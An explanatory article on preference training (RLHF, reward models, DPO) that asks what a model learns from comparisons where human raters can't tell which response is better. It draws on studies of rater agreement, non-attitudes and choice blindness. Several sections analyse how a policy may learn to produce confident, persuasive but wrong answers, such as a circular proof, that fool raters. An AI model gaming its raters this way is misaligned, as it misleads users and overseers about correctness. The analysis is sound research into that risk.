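# What preference training learns from comparisons where human raters perform at chance

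## How comparisons train a model, and what "at chance" means

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. In each comparison, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks one as better. Further training then shifts the model towards the kind of response raters chose. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is called RLAIF when another AI model does the judging. Developers like comparisons because judging a response is easier than writing one. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it themselves. That holds up to a point, beyond which raters can't tell which response is better. They still have to pick one, and the pick goes into the training data with all the others.

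Suppose a model offers two proofs that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Proof A assumes that n is not a multiple of 3, so n has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. It squares both, gets a multiple of 3 plus 1 each time, and concludes that n² can't be a multiple of 3 either. Proof B takes an n whose square is a multiple of 3, writes n = 3m, squares it to get 3(3m²), and concludes that the theorem holds. Proof B is shorter and its equations look correct, but it is invalid because it assumes n = 3m, which is what it was supposed to prove.

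Both are condensed versions of real student work. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) showed the originals and two other failed proofs to eight undergraduates, one at a time. On first reading, five students accepted Proof A and three were unsure. Four accepted Proof B and only two rejected it. One student "liked" Proof B and could "see it better than the rest". Over all four arguments, 46% of first judgments were right, 25% were wrong and 28% were "unsure", which the Seldens considered about as good as guessing. That is a little harsh, since 15 of the 23 definite judgments were right. But a rater choosing between A and B may not be able to answer "unsure".

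Better judges have the same trouble with harder mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), people grading research-level AI proofs agreed far more often on whether the end result was correct than on whether the logic was wrong. Model judges have a related weakness. Of the 20 largest grading disagreements inspected in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), 80% involved proofs with polished presentation but fundamental logical errors. Developers also miss errors in their own output. OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

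Suppose a rater compares A and B, can't see the problem, and picks B. What does the model learn from that choice?

### From the click to the trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the textbook pipeline, used for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A single ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

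Other developers use other interfaces. Lambert describes a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's Claude models that has no middle, so raters must favor one response. Almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which makes a strong, well-founded preference look the same as an indifferent choice. Little else in the data distinguishes them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that available datasets typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, but only sometimes rater IDs.

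The comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. A margin of 0 means the reward model gives each response a 50% chance of winning, and a margin of 2 means 88% for A. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

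loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model already scores A above B by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the rater picks A and 2.13 when the rater picks B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.12 when the rater picks A and 0.88 when the rater picks B. The loss has no term for whether the rater was informed or guessing, so a guess that contradicts the model's scores here produces a gradient about seven times as large as an informed choice that agrees with them.

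The training objective also has no term for the rater's reasons, only for the label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises this at length, arguing that the reward model has to infer which qualities of the response decided the label from patterns across similar examples, and that it tends to learn surface correlations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point neutrally, saying that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using. The formula fits equally well whether raters judge by rigour or by brevity and a confident tone.

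The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, that only the difference in scores matters, and that it makes no difference who the annotator is (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). These assumptions often fail in practice. The last one matters most for hard comparisons, because it treats every disagreement between raters as random variation around one shared preference. It doesn't account for a group of raters who are all fooled by the same trick.

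The last step trains the policy, the language model that people will actually use. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

for a prompt x and a response y, where π is the policy's probability of writing y, π_ref is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. From here on the reward model stands in for the rater, on responses that no rater has seen. Whatever it took from the click on Proof B, it can now apply to other people's questions.

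*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which applies the same loss to the policy, with β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] in place of the score r. This removes the separate reward model, but the rater's choice enters through the same formula.

### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

When people call raters "reliable", they can mean several things. Accuracy is how often raters choose the response favoured by the gold label, which is the verdict researchers treat as true based on a known answer, a test or careful expert work. Agreement is how often two raters choose the same response, whether or not it is the better one. Consistency is how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same comparison again. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires only a second rater, while the hardest items often have no gold label.

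Agreement between raters doesn't measure their accuracy. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. Now suppose two raters ignore correctness and each independently pick the more assertive response 80% of the time. By the same calculation, they also agree on 68% of items, but if assertiveness is unrelated to correctness on these items, their accuracy is 50%.

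| | Raters who follow correctness | Raters who follow assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy on the items where both agree | 94% | 50% |
| Share of agreed choices that go to the more assertive response | 50% | 94% |

A developer can't tell these pairs of raters apart by agreement alone, and the lower half of the table shows that filtering by agreement can make the data favor assertiveness even more. If the developer keeps only the comparisons on which both raters agree, accuracy rises from 80% to 94% for the raters who follow correctness. For the raters who follow assertiveness, accuracy stays at 50%, while the share of choices going to the assertive response rises from 80% to 94%.

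Without assumptions about how raters decide, we can infer little about their accuracy from how often they agree. When two raters disagree, exactly one is right, and when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 68% is therefore compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from 16% to 84%. The trained labelers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time, which widens the range slightly, to between 14% and 86%. Nobody believes that accuracy on ordinary prompts is near the bottom of that range, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

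Consistency has similar limits. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers to their own past questions. They chose the same answer 68.0% of the time (the match with the worked example is a coincidence). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Only 29 of the preferences were slight, which is too few to distinguish 58.6% from coin-flipping or to be sure that the gap between strong and slight preferences is real. Low consistency is still a bad sign, because a rater whose second answer bears no relation to the first can't be tracking correctness.

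High consistency is only weak evidence that a rater can tell which response is better, though, because a rater who always picks the longer one will also repeat every choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences, give a subtler example. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give stable ratings, but of something other than what the developer meant. They also found an inconsistent annotator, who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

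### What counts as being at chance

A chance-level comparison is one on which raters' accuracy is about 50%, regardless of how much they agree with each other. Researchers usually measure accuracy over a pool of comparisons, and a pool can average 50% either because raters are guessing on each item or because they do well on some items and badly on others. The raters described earlier, who follow assertiveness, are right 80% of the time on the half of the items where the assertive response is correct, and 20% of the time on the half where it is wrong. Their accuracy averages 50%, even though it isn't close to 50% on any single item.

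Whether raters perform at chance depends on the raters and their circumstances as much as on the item. The students in Selden and Selden's study went from 46% correct to 81% by the end of an interview of about an hour. The interviewer, who was also their instructor, asked questions and kept them thinking but never told them which arguments were proofs. Some of the rise came from students no longer being allowed to answer "unsure" by the end, but wrong answers also fell, from eight to six. A rater with a few minutes per comparison and nobody to talk to has neither that much time nor that kind of questioning.

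The gold label may also be wrong. Inglis and Alcock report in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* that when another researcher gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians, they were unanimous on only two. Checkers can also make simpler mistakes. One reviewer's objection described in *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) was plausible and came with a possible counterexample, but it concerned an altered version of the formula in the manuscript, and the auditors withdrew it.

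Raters are "at chance" only when one response is in fact better and they can't tell which. Some comparisons have no correct answer. Lambert, for example, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. If raters split evenly on the poems, they are not at chance in any useful sense, because they have different tastes and there is nothing for them to get wrong. Many real comparisons involve both taste and correctness. A rater who prefers an elegant but invalid proof to an ugly but valid one may be expressing real taste while getting the mathematics wrong.

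### Noise, persuasiveness or nothing

There are three candidate answers to what the click on Proof B teaches.

On one view, raters who can't tell which response is better produce noise, meaning random errors unrelated to any feature of the responses. The reward model fits some of these errors, which makes its scores less reliable, including on similar items that raters judged well. The errors in its scores shouldn't consistently favor any kind of response. Collecting more labels should reduce the problem, and removing the chance-level comparisons should give a better model.

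Another possibility is that the model learns to be persuasive. Raters who can't see an error have to judge by something else, and if many of them rely on the same feature, such as confidence, length or tidy layout, they make the same mistake. The reward model then learns to score that feature highly, and the policy learns to produce it. Rater approval should rise while accuracy against gold labels stays flat or falls. More labels from the same kind of rater would reinforce the effect. Removing the chance-level comparisons should make the model less assertive.

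The remaining possibility is that the model learns nothing from chance-level comparisons. In that case, contradictory choices cancel, the margin on such pairs stays near zero, and the comparisons that raters can judge determine how the model behaves. A developer could delete the chance-level comparisons and train much the same model, so the wages paid to collect them would be wasted. The model would also have learned nothing about telling valid proofs from invalid ones on hard problems, which may be the bigger loss.

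These answers can each be true of different comparisons in the same dataset, and it is hard to tell which one applies to a given comparison. Even an inconsistent rater may not be guessing at random. When Ghafouri and colleagues looked at ratings of how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent annotators were also more lenient, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They read this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. The scale could explain part of the effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if their reading is right, inconsistent raters shift the average rating toward leniency.

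## How often raters agree, and why they disagree

A model may learn noise, persuasiveness or nothing from a hard comparison, depending on why raters choose as they do. Much of the evidence comes from disagreements between raters, because a developer can count those without knowing which response is better. Two people comparing the same pair of responses typically agree between 55% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they both chose by flipping a coin.

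### Agreement on ordinary prompts

The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. They had all done well on a screening test of how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Ouyang and colleagues also hired labelers from the same vendors without the test, and these agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time. So screening didn't raise agreement. It may have selected people who notice more things to disagree about, though that is a guess. Researchers did no better than contractors, agreeing with one another 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, in earlier work on summaries.

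Anthropic's figure from the same year is lower. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic chose its raters for their writing rather than their judgment, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. The 63% excludes every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference.

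Raters with more education don't obviously agree more often. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, four native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree judged each pair of responses. Their average agreement was 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

### Correcting for luck

Raw percentages are hard to compare across studies, because raters agree by luck more often in some setups than in others. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

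κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater picked each option at their usual rate but independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs, each picks the left response half the time, and they agree on 70 pairs. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. Now suppose two raters sort 100 responses into harmful and harmless, each calls 90 of them harmless, and they agree on 85. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.17, even though they agree more often than the first two raters.

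Kappa doesn't correct for a bias that raters share. The two raters in the earlier example each pick the more assertive response 80% of the time and agree on 68% of pairs. If the assertive response appears on the left half the time, each rater picks left about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is a respectable 0.36. Had the same choices been recorded as "assertive" or "not assertive", chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0. Developers record left and right because nobody has labeled the responses for assertiveness.

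Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind two datasets whose publishers had released only the combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and could call a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between two responses' scores was treated as a preference. Raters favored opposite responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

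Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Ratings of "A slightly better" and "A significantly better" are one step apart and count 1, while ratings at opposite ends of a five-point scale are four steps apart and count 16. Weighted this way, disagreement was 73% of the level expected by chance in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2.

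The 39% makes raters seem to disagree more than they do, because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. If every rater picks the favored response 90% of the time, two raters disagree on 18% of pairs, but a panel of four has at least one dissenter on 34%. By contrast, agreement measured on the original public release of HelpSteer2 will be too high, because that release leaves out samples with high disagreement.

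### Experts and close calls

Experts often disagree even when they have time to read carefully. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports, with three experts on each pair. Experts had to read both reports in full and could not declare a tie. The guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the team flagged anything under three minutes. Experts agreed only 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

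Kappa was 0.428 overall, with 0.503 for law and 0.348 for the arts, which fits the idea that people agree more where they can check things. But the gap is smaller than it looks. With two options in random positions, those kappas correspond to agreement of about 75% in law and 67% in the arts. If taste caused most of the disagreement, one would expect legal reports to do much better than that. (Legal reports can also differ in length and layout, so taste isn't absent there.)

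We also can't tell from the 71.4% agreement rate how many of these comparisons were coin flips. Every expert might pick the same report on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 57%. Or all pairs might be equally difficult, with each expert picking the report most experts would prefer 83% of the time. Either case would produce about 71.4% agreement, and three experts would be unanimous on about 57% of pairs, close to what Lv and colleagues observed. A larger panel could distinguish the two cases, but three forced choices per pair can't. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. That bound is right in the first case, but in the second, a model that always picked the report most experts would prefer would match the three experts' majority vote about 92% of the time.

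These pairs were close by design. For each query, the team discarded reports with evident factual errors and kept the two best. Closeness probably lowers agreement. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) provides suggestive evidence of this from reports on computer science. Five experts ranked reports from six systems in sets of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. Two experts ranked each set. They agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing the best and worst systems, and 55.3% when comparing the top two, which were variants of the same system. If the researchers sampled systems evenly, each pairing came up only about 40 times, so the gap is less than two standard errors.

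Hwang's experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs overall. This is further above chance than it seems, because they could also call ties. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs that only one expert called a tie. That can't be right as stated, because half credit on all of the remaining 45% would bring the total to only 77.5%. Full credit would be consistent with the 82.9% figure, and would mean that the experts named opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

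How close two responses are matters for training because models keep improving. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* predicted in 2022 that better samples would be harder to tell apart. Anthropic's reward models became less accurate when both responses had high scores, partly because they lacked high-quality examples to learn from. But raters who compare two outputs of a strong model are closer to Hwang's 55% case than to the 73% case.

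Raters also disagree with their own earlier choices. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices, even though they were judging answers to their own questions. The scale had a middle option, so some of the changes may have been from a preference to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer. Slight preferences were less consistent, so the researchers kept only the clear ones for their reward model, 291 of 821 judgments.

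### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues categorized disagreements by what seemed to divide the raters. They developed the categories from 100 disagreements in each dataset, then had three people code 50 more from each. The table shows the share of disagreements involving each cause, leaving out two refusal categories with 5% or less. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

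| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement occurs without anyone being fooled, because raters can prefer different responses without either side making a mistake. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. In one response the model described itself as a database, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

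Only the errors row matters for chance-level comparisons. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and a response confidently gave the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know number theory could easily accept that. But the row also includes errors that both raters noticed and weighed differently. Disputes involving errors make up about 5% of all comparisons in MultiPref (14% of 39%) and 6% in HelpSteer2 (24% of 24%).

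The share of undetected errors could be higher than 6%. If every rater misses a flaw, they agree, and the pair is left out of a sample of disagreements. Coders can also miss errors, just as raters do. A coder who misses a subtle error will see one long answer and one short one, and attribute the disagreement to length. The taxonomy is good evidence that many disagreements are about taste, but much weaker evidence that hidden errors are rare.

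Developers who follow the common practice of deleting disputed pairs because they seem too hard to judge will mostly delete disagreements about length and format. Keeping those pairs is also a problem, since reward models score the two responses in a disputed pair almost as far apart as those in an undisputed one.

Forced choices also hide cases in which a rater would be happy with either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately, with three people rating each of 107 prompts. One prompt was about the date of Malaysia's independence, where 1957 and 1963 are both defensible, depending on whether one means the Federation of Malaya or Malaysia itself. On 79% of prompts, more than one response won a majority, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one response that most raters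 accepted.

The 79% reflects how readily participants accepted responses and doesn't by itself show that they agreed on which ones were good. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-supported response. Chua and colleagues have better evidence in the written justifications, some of which give coherent local reasons for accepting a response that lost. The high acceptance rate is also informative, because people who find two of three answers acceptable will still pick a winner if the interface requires one.

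### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people sometimes give answers with no opinion behind them, called non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. People give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The pattern of answers changes a lot when a survey adds an "I don't know" option, which comparison interfaces usually lack.

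Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and another 32% as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that just repeated the prompt. Only one looked like a real but wavering preference.

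These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues count an inconsistent rating as a non-attitude when the content offers no plausible basis for a preference, so the finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is close to true by definition. Raters also scored single responses rather than choosing between two. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task than answering the abstract questions Converse studied.

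The obvious rival explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. That difference is hard to explain as a considered opinion about reactors, but it could easily be one careless click, and attention checks are too easy to pass to rule that out.

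A rater comparing two proofs she can't follow is in much the same position as Converse's respondents, except that one of the proofs is wrong. Her answer is therefore either right or wrong, even though it may reflect little about what she values.

Asking raters to explain themselves doesn't solve the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a version of psychology's choice blindness experiment, in which the experimenter secretly swaps what someone has chosen. Each of 50 online participants compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed a response under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and participants had to justify the choice. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected.

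Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" through the planet Venus. When shown the other answer instead, which simply called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Participants who didn't report the swap may still have cared which response won. The page displayed only one response, so they had to remember which of two short, unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some may have noticed the swap without saying so. When answers to a later questionnaire are included, 40% of participants showed some awareness. Complaints about the quality of the swapped response didn't count as detection unless the participant said it was the wrong one. Some participants also gave justifications that matched the response they had originally picked.

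The experiment does undermine the use of written justifications to check labels. Lv's team collected a short reason for every choice and used it for auditing. An auditor can't learn much from a fluent reason if people write equally fluent reasons for choices they never made. Wu found that justifications for undetected swaps were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for real choices.

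Wu's participants also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Over roughly 1,000 choices, that is slightly better than chance. Those labels are the choices of earlier crowdworkers, so the disagreement doesn't show who was right.

### Accuracy against a gold label

Agreement, retests and justifications all leave that question open. Measuring accuracy requires a gold label, and someone has to produce it.

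People do reasonably well on fairly easy comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports that people averaged 75% on Anthropic's evaluation set for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in which each comparison has a designated better response. Before Lv's experts could start, they had to match at least 80% of the labels that the researchers had settled on for 20 practice pairs after extensive discussion. That threshold fits the experts' agreement with each other rather well, since two raters who are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes would agree 68% of the time. But the practice labels are a careful consensus about overall quality, and nobody could look up the answers.

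GPQA, a benchmark from 2023, is much harder and has definite answers. It contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the internet. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%, even though they had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they identified in retrospect.

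GPQA's multiple-choice scores can be roughly converted to accuracy at comparing two responses, if we assume that people either know the answer or guess. The outsiders' 34% on four options then means that they knew about 12% of the answers. Choosing between one right and one wrong response, they would know the answer 12% of the time and guess otherwise, which gives 56%. The same calculation gives the experts 77%, or 83% with the adjustment. So clever, diligent outsiders with half an hour would do only slightly better than chance, and few raters have that long. The outsiders might do worse than 56% if the wrong response came with a persuasive explanation, which GPQA's options don't have.

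GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest subset of GPQA when the benchmark came out. Models have improved a great deal since then, while people answering questions outside their field presumably haven't, so raters on such questions now judge models that know far more than they do.

In Selden and Selden's study of proofs, undergraduates judged only 46% of arguments correctly on first reading. Hwang's team had 15 researchers check 80 factual claims from research reports against the cited sources. The researchers and a model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. This suggests that researchers are stricter than the model, but without a gold label it can't show that they are more accurate.

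### Telling taste, carelessness and undetectable error apart

To find out why raters chose as they did, a developer can repeat the comparison, give raters more time, and ask an expert to judge the same responses. No single test is enough, because different causes can produce the same result.

| | Taste | Carelessness | Undetectable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the comparison days later | Choice mostly stays the same | Choice often changes | Changes if the rater was guessing, stays the same if a cue misled them |
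| Allow more time and pay for accuracy | Little change | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| Get an expert verdict | Experts split, or find both responses sound | Experts agree, and the rater could have found the flaw | Experts agree, and the rater couldn't have found the flaw alone |

The easiest test is to ask the same rater to judge the same pair again. The developer should also swap left and right, and reword the prompt without changing its meaning, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. If the choice changes with the position or the wording, it wasn't about the content, but a consistent choice could still reflect either a stable taste or a repeated mistake. For example, the rater who picked the circular Proof B because it was shorter will probably pick it again next week.

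Giving raters more time shows whether they missed an error through carelessness or inability. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links, even though their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful". They could have detected the problem with one click, but Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. In GPQA, by contrast, people with half an hour and a search engine still scored not far above chance. Whether an error is detectable depends on the rater and the help they have. For example, an hour of questions from an interviewer helped the Seldens' students a great deal.

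Expert verdicts are expensive, and because experts also disagree, at least two should judge each comparison independently. It helps if they identify the line that fails, because a specific flaw is easier to verify than an overall preference. The developer can then ask the rater about the flaw. A rater who says they missed it made an error, while one who says they saw it but still found the other answer more useful was expressing a preference.

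Hwang and colleagues tried something similar with 151 passages on which an expert and a model judge disagreed about relevance. They showed the experts the model's reasoning when it was available, and let them keep their answer, switch, or call the difference subjective. Experts kept their answer about 15% to 17% of the time. Those judging questions near their field switched more often, while those judging questions they had written themselves more often called the difference subjective. Experts may have switched because they recognised a mistake, or just because the model's reasoning was persuasive. An expert's objection could also persuade an ordinary rater who hasn't recognised a mistake, so the developer should include a few false objections and see how many raters accept them.

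The procedure works better on groups of comparisons than on single ones. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 50% by the usual statistical standards takes about 200 independent judgments, which is too many to collect for one pair of proofs. But a developer can take a few hundred pairs of one kind, such as short proofs in number theory, and estimate how much of the raters' difficulty comes from each cause. The developer can then say how likely it is that the click on Proof B was a guess, a slip or a preference for short proofs, though not which one it was.

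## What random labels do to a reward model

The mildest explanation for the click on Proof B is that the rater had no idea and guessed. If every error in the data were a guess like that, the reward model would mostly become less confident rather than mistaken. The loss function implies this, given enough data, and experiments with deliberately corrupted labels broadly support it. The experiments also produced a few results that the theory doesn't predict.

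### The pull of a coin flip

Suppose many raters compare A and B, and a fraction q of them pick A. Writing m for the margin r_A − r_B, the average loss on this pair is

L(m) = −q log sigmoid(m) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(−m)

The slope of log sigmoid(m) is 1 − sigmoid(m), and the slope of log sigmoid(−m) is −sigmoid(m), so the gradient of the loss is

dL/dm = −q[1 − sigmoid(m)] + (1 − q) sigmoid(m) = sigmoid(m) − q

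Gradient descent raises the margin m while sigmoid(m) is below q, the share of raters who pick A, and lowers it while sigmoid(m) is above q. The margin settles where the two are equal, at m = ln[q/(1 − q)]. If 90% of raters pick A, the margin settles at ln(9) ≈ 2.20.

With coin-flip labels, the probability q that the label favors A is 0.5, and the margin settles at 0. If the reward model already gives A a margin of 2, the gradient is 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, and training lowers the margin even if A is better. This could make the reward model less accurate on hard items. For example, a reward model built from a strong language model may detect circular reasoning in Proof B that the raters miss, and coin-flip labels would train it to score the two proofs equally.

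In DPO, the margin measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. At a margin of 0, the policy therefore keeps its original preference between A and B, which may be strong.

### Guesses mixed in with good labels

Developers don't usually know which labels are guesses. Suppose 80% of comparisons have labels that are 90% correct, the other 20% have random labels, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. The overall share of correct labels is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so the fitted margin falls from ln(9) = 2.20 to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52.

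A coin flip is right half the time, so replacing 20% of the labels with coin flips does the same damage as reversing 10% of them. In general, reversing a random fraction e of the labels changes q to a new value q′, where

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(q − ½)

As long as e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so most labels still favor the same response as before. A strong preference also stays stronger than a weak one.

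| Share of coin flips | Equivalent share of reversed labels | Margin where good labels are 90% correct | Margin where good labels are 70% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Smaller margins change the policy less. If reinforcement learning reaches its optimum, it multiplies the policy's odds of writing A rather than B by exp(m/β), where m is the margin and β is the penalty strength. With β at 1, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9, and a margin of 1.52 by 4.6. A developer can roughly make up the difference by lowering β, so evenly spread guessing isn't much of a problem.

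But guesses are unlikely to be evenly spread. A reward model can easily distinguish proofs from recipes, so if raters judge recipes well and guess on proofs, it will fit a margin of 2.20 on recipes and 0 on proofs. The policy then gets a strong reward for better recipes but no extra reward for valid proofs. Lowering β doesn't help, because exp(0/β) is 1 for any β.

### Luck and memorisation

All of this assumes unlimited data. With a finite number of comparisons, N, chance also affects what the model learns, and its effect grows as the labels get noisier. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove a guarantee for a simplified setting in which examples form two clusters. The trained model's error stays near zero if the flip rate is below one half by at least a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N). Raising the flip rate from 10%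 to 40% reduces its distance from one half from 0.4 to 0.1, so the same guarantee requires about 16 times as many comparisons, ignoring the logarithm. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the expected error is one half regardless of the size of the dataset.

By the same formula, if half the comparisons are labeled at random, the guarantee requires about four times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels. A developer who could identify and delete the randomly labeled comparisons would need only twice as many as with clean labels.

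Im and Li tested their theory on short statements that either fit a given persona or don't. These are much easier to separate than a valid proof and a circular one, and less separated clusters need more data. Hard comparisons are therefore more difficult to learn from, because their labels are noisier and the pattern is fainter.

In a small dataset, coin flips also create accidental preferences. Suppose that in each of 100 coin-flip comparisons, one response has a table and the other doesn't. The response with the table should win about 50 times, but 60 wins wouldn't be remarkable and would give tables a reward margin of ln(60/40) = 0.41. Over 10,000 comparisons, a similarly likely split would be 51–49, which gives a margin of only 0.04. A large network can respond to thousands of features, so some will be rewarded by chance. Reinforcement learning then favors high-scoring responses, even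 when their scores come from these accidents.

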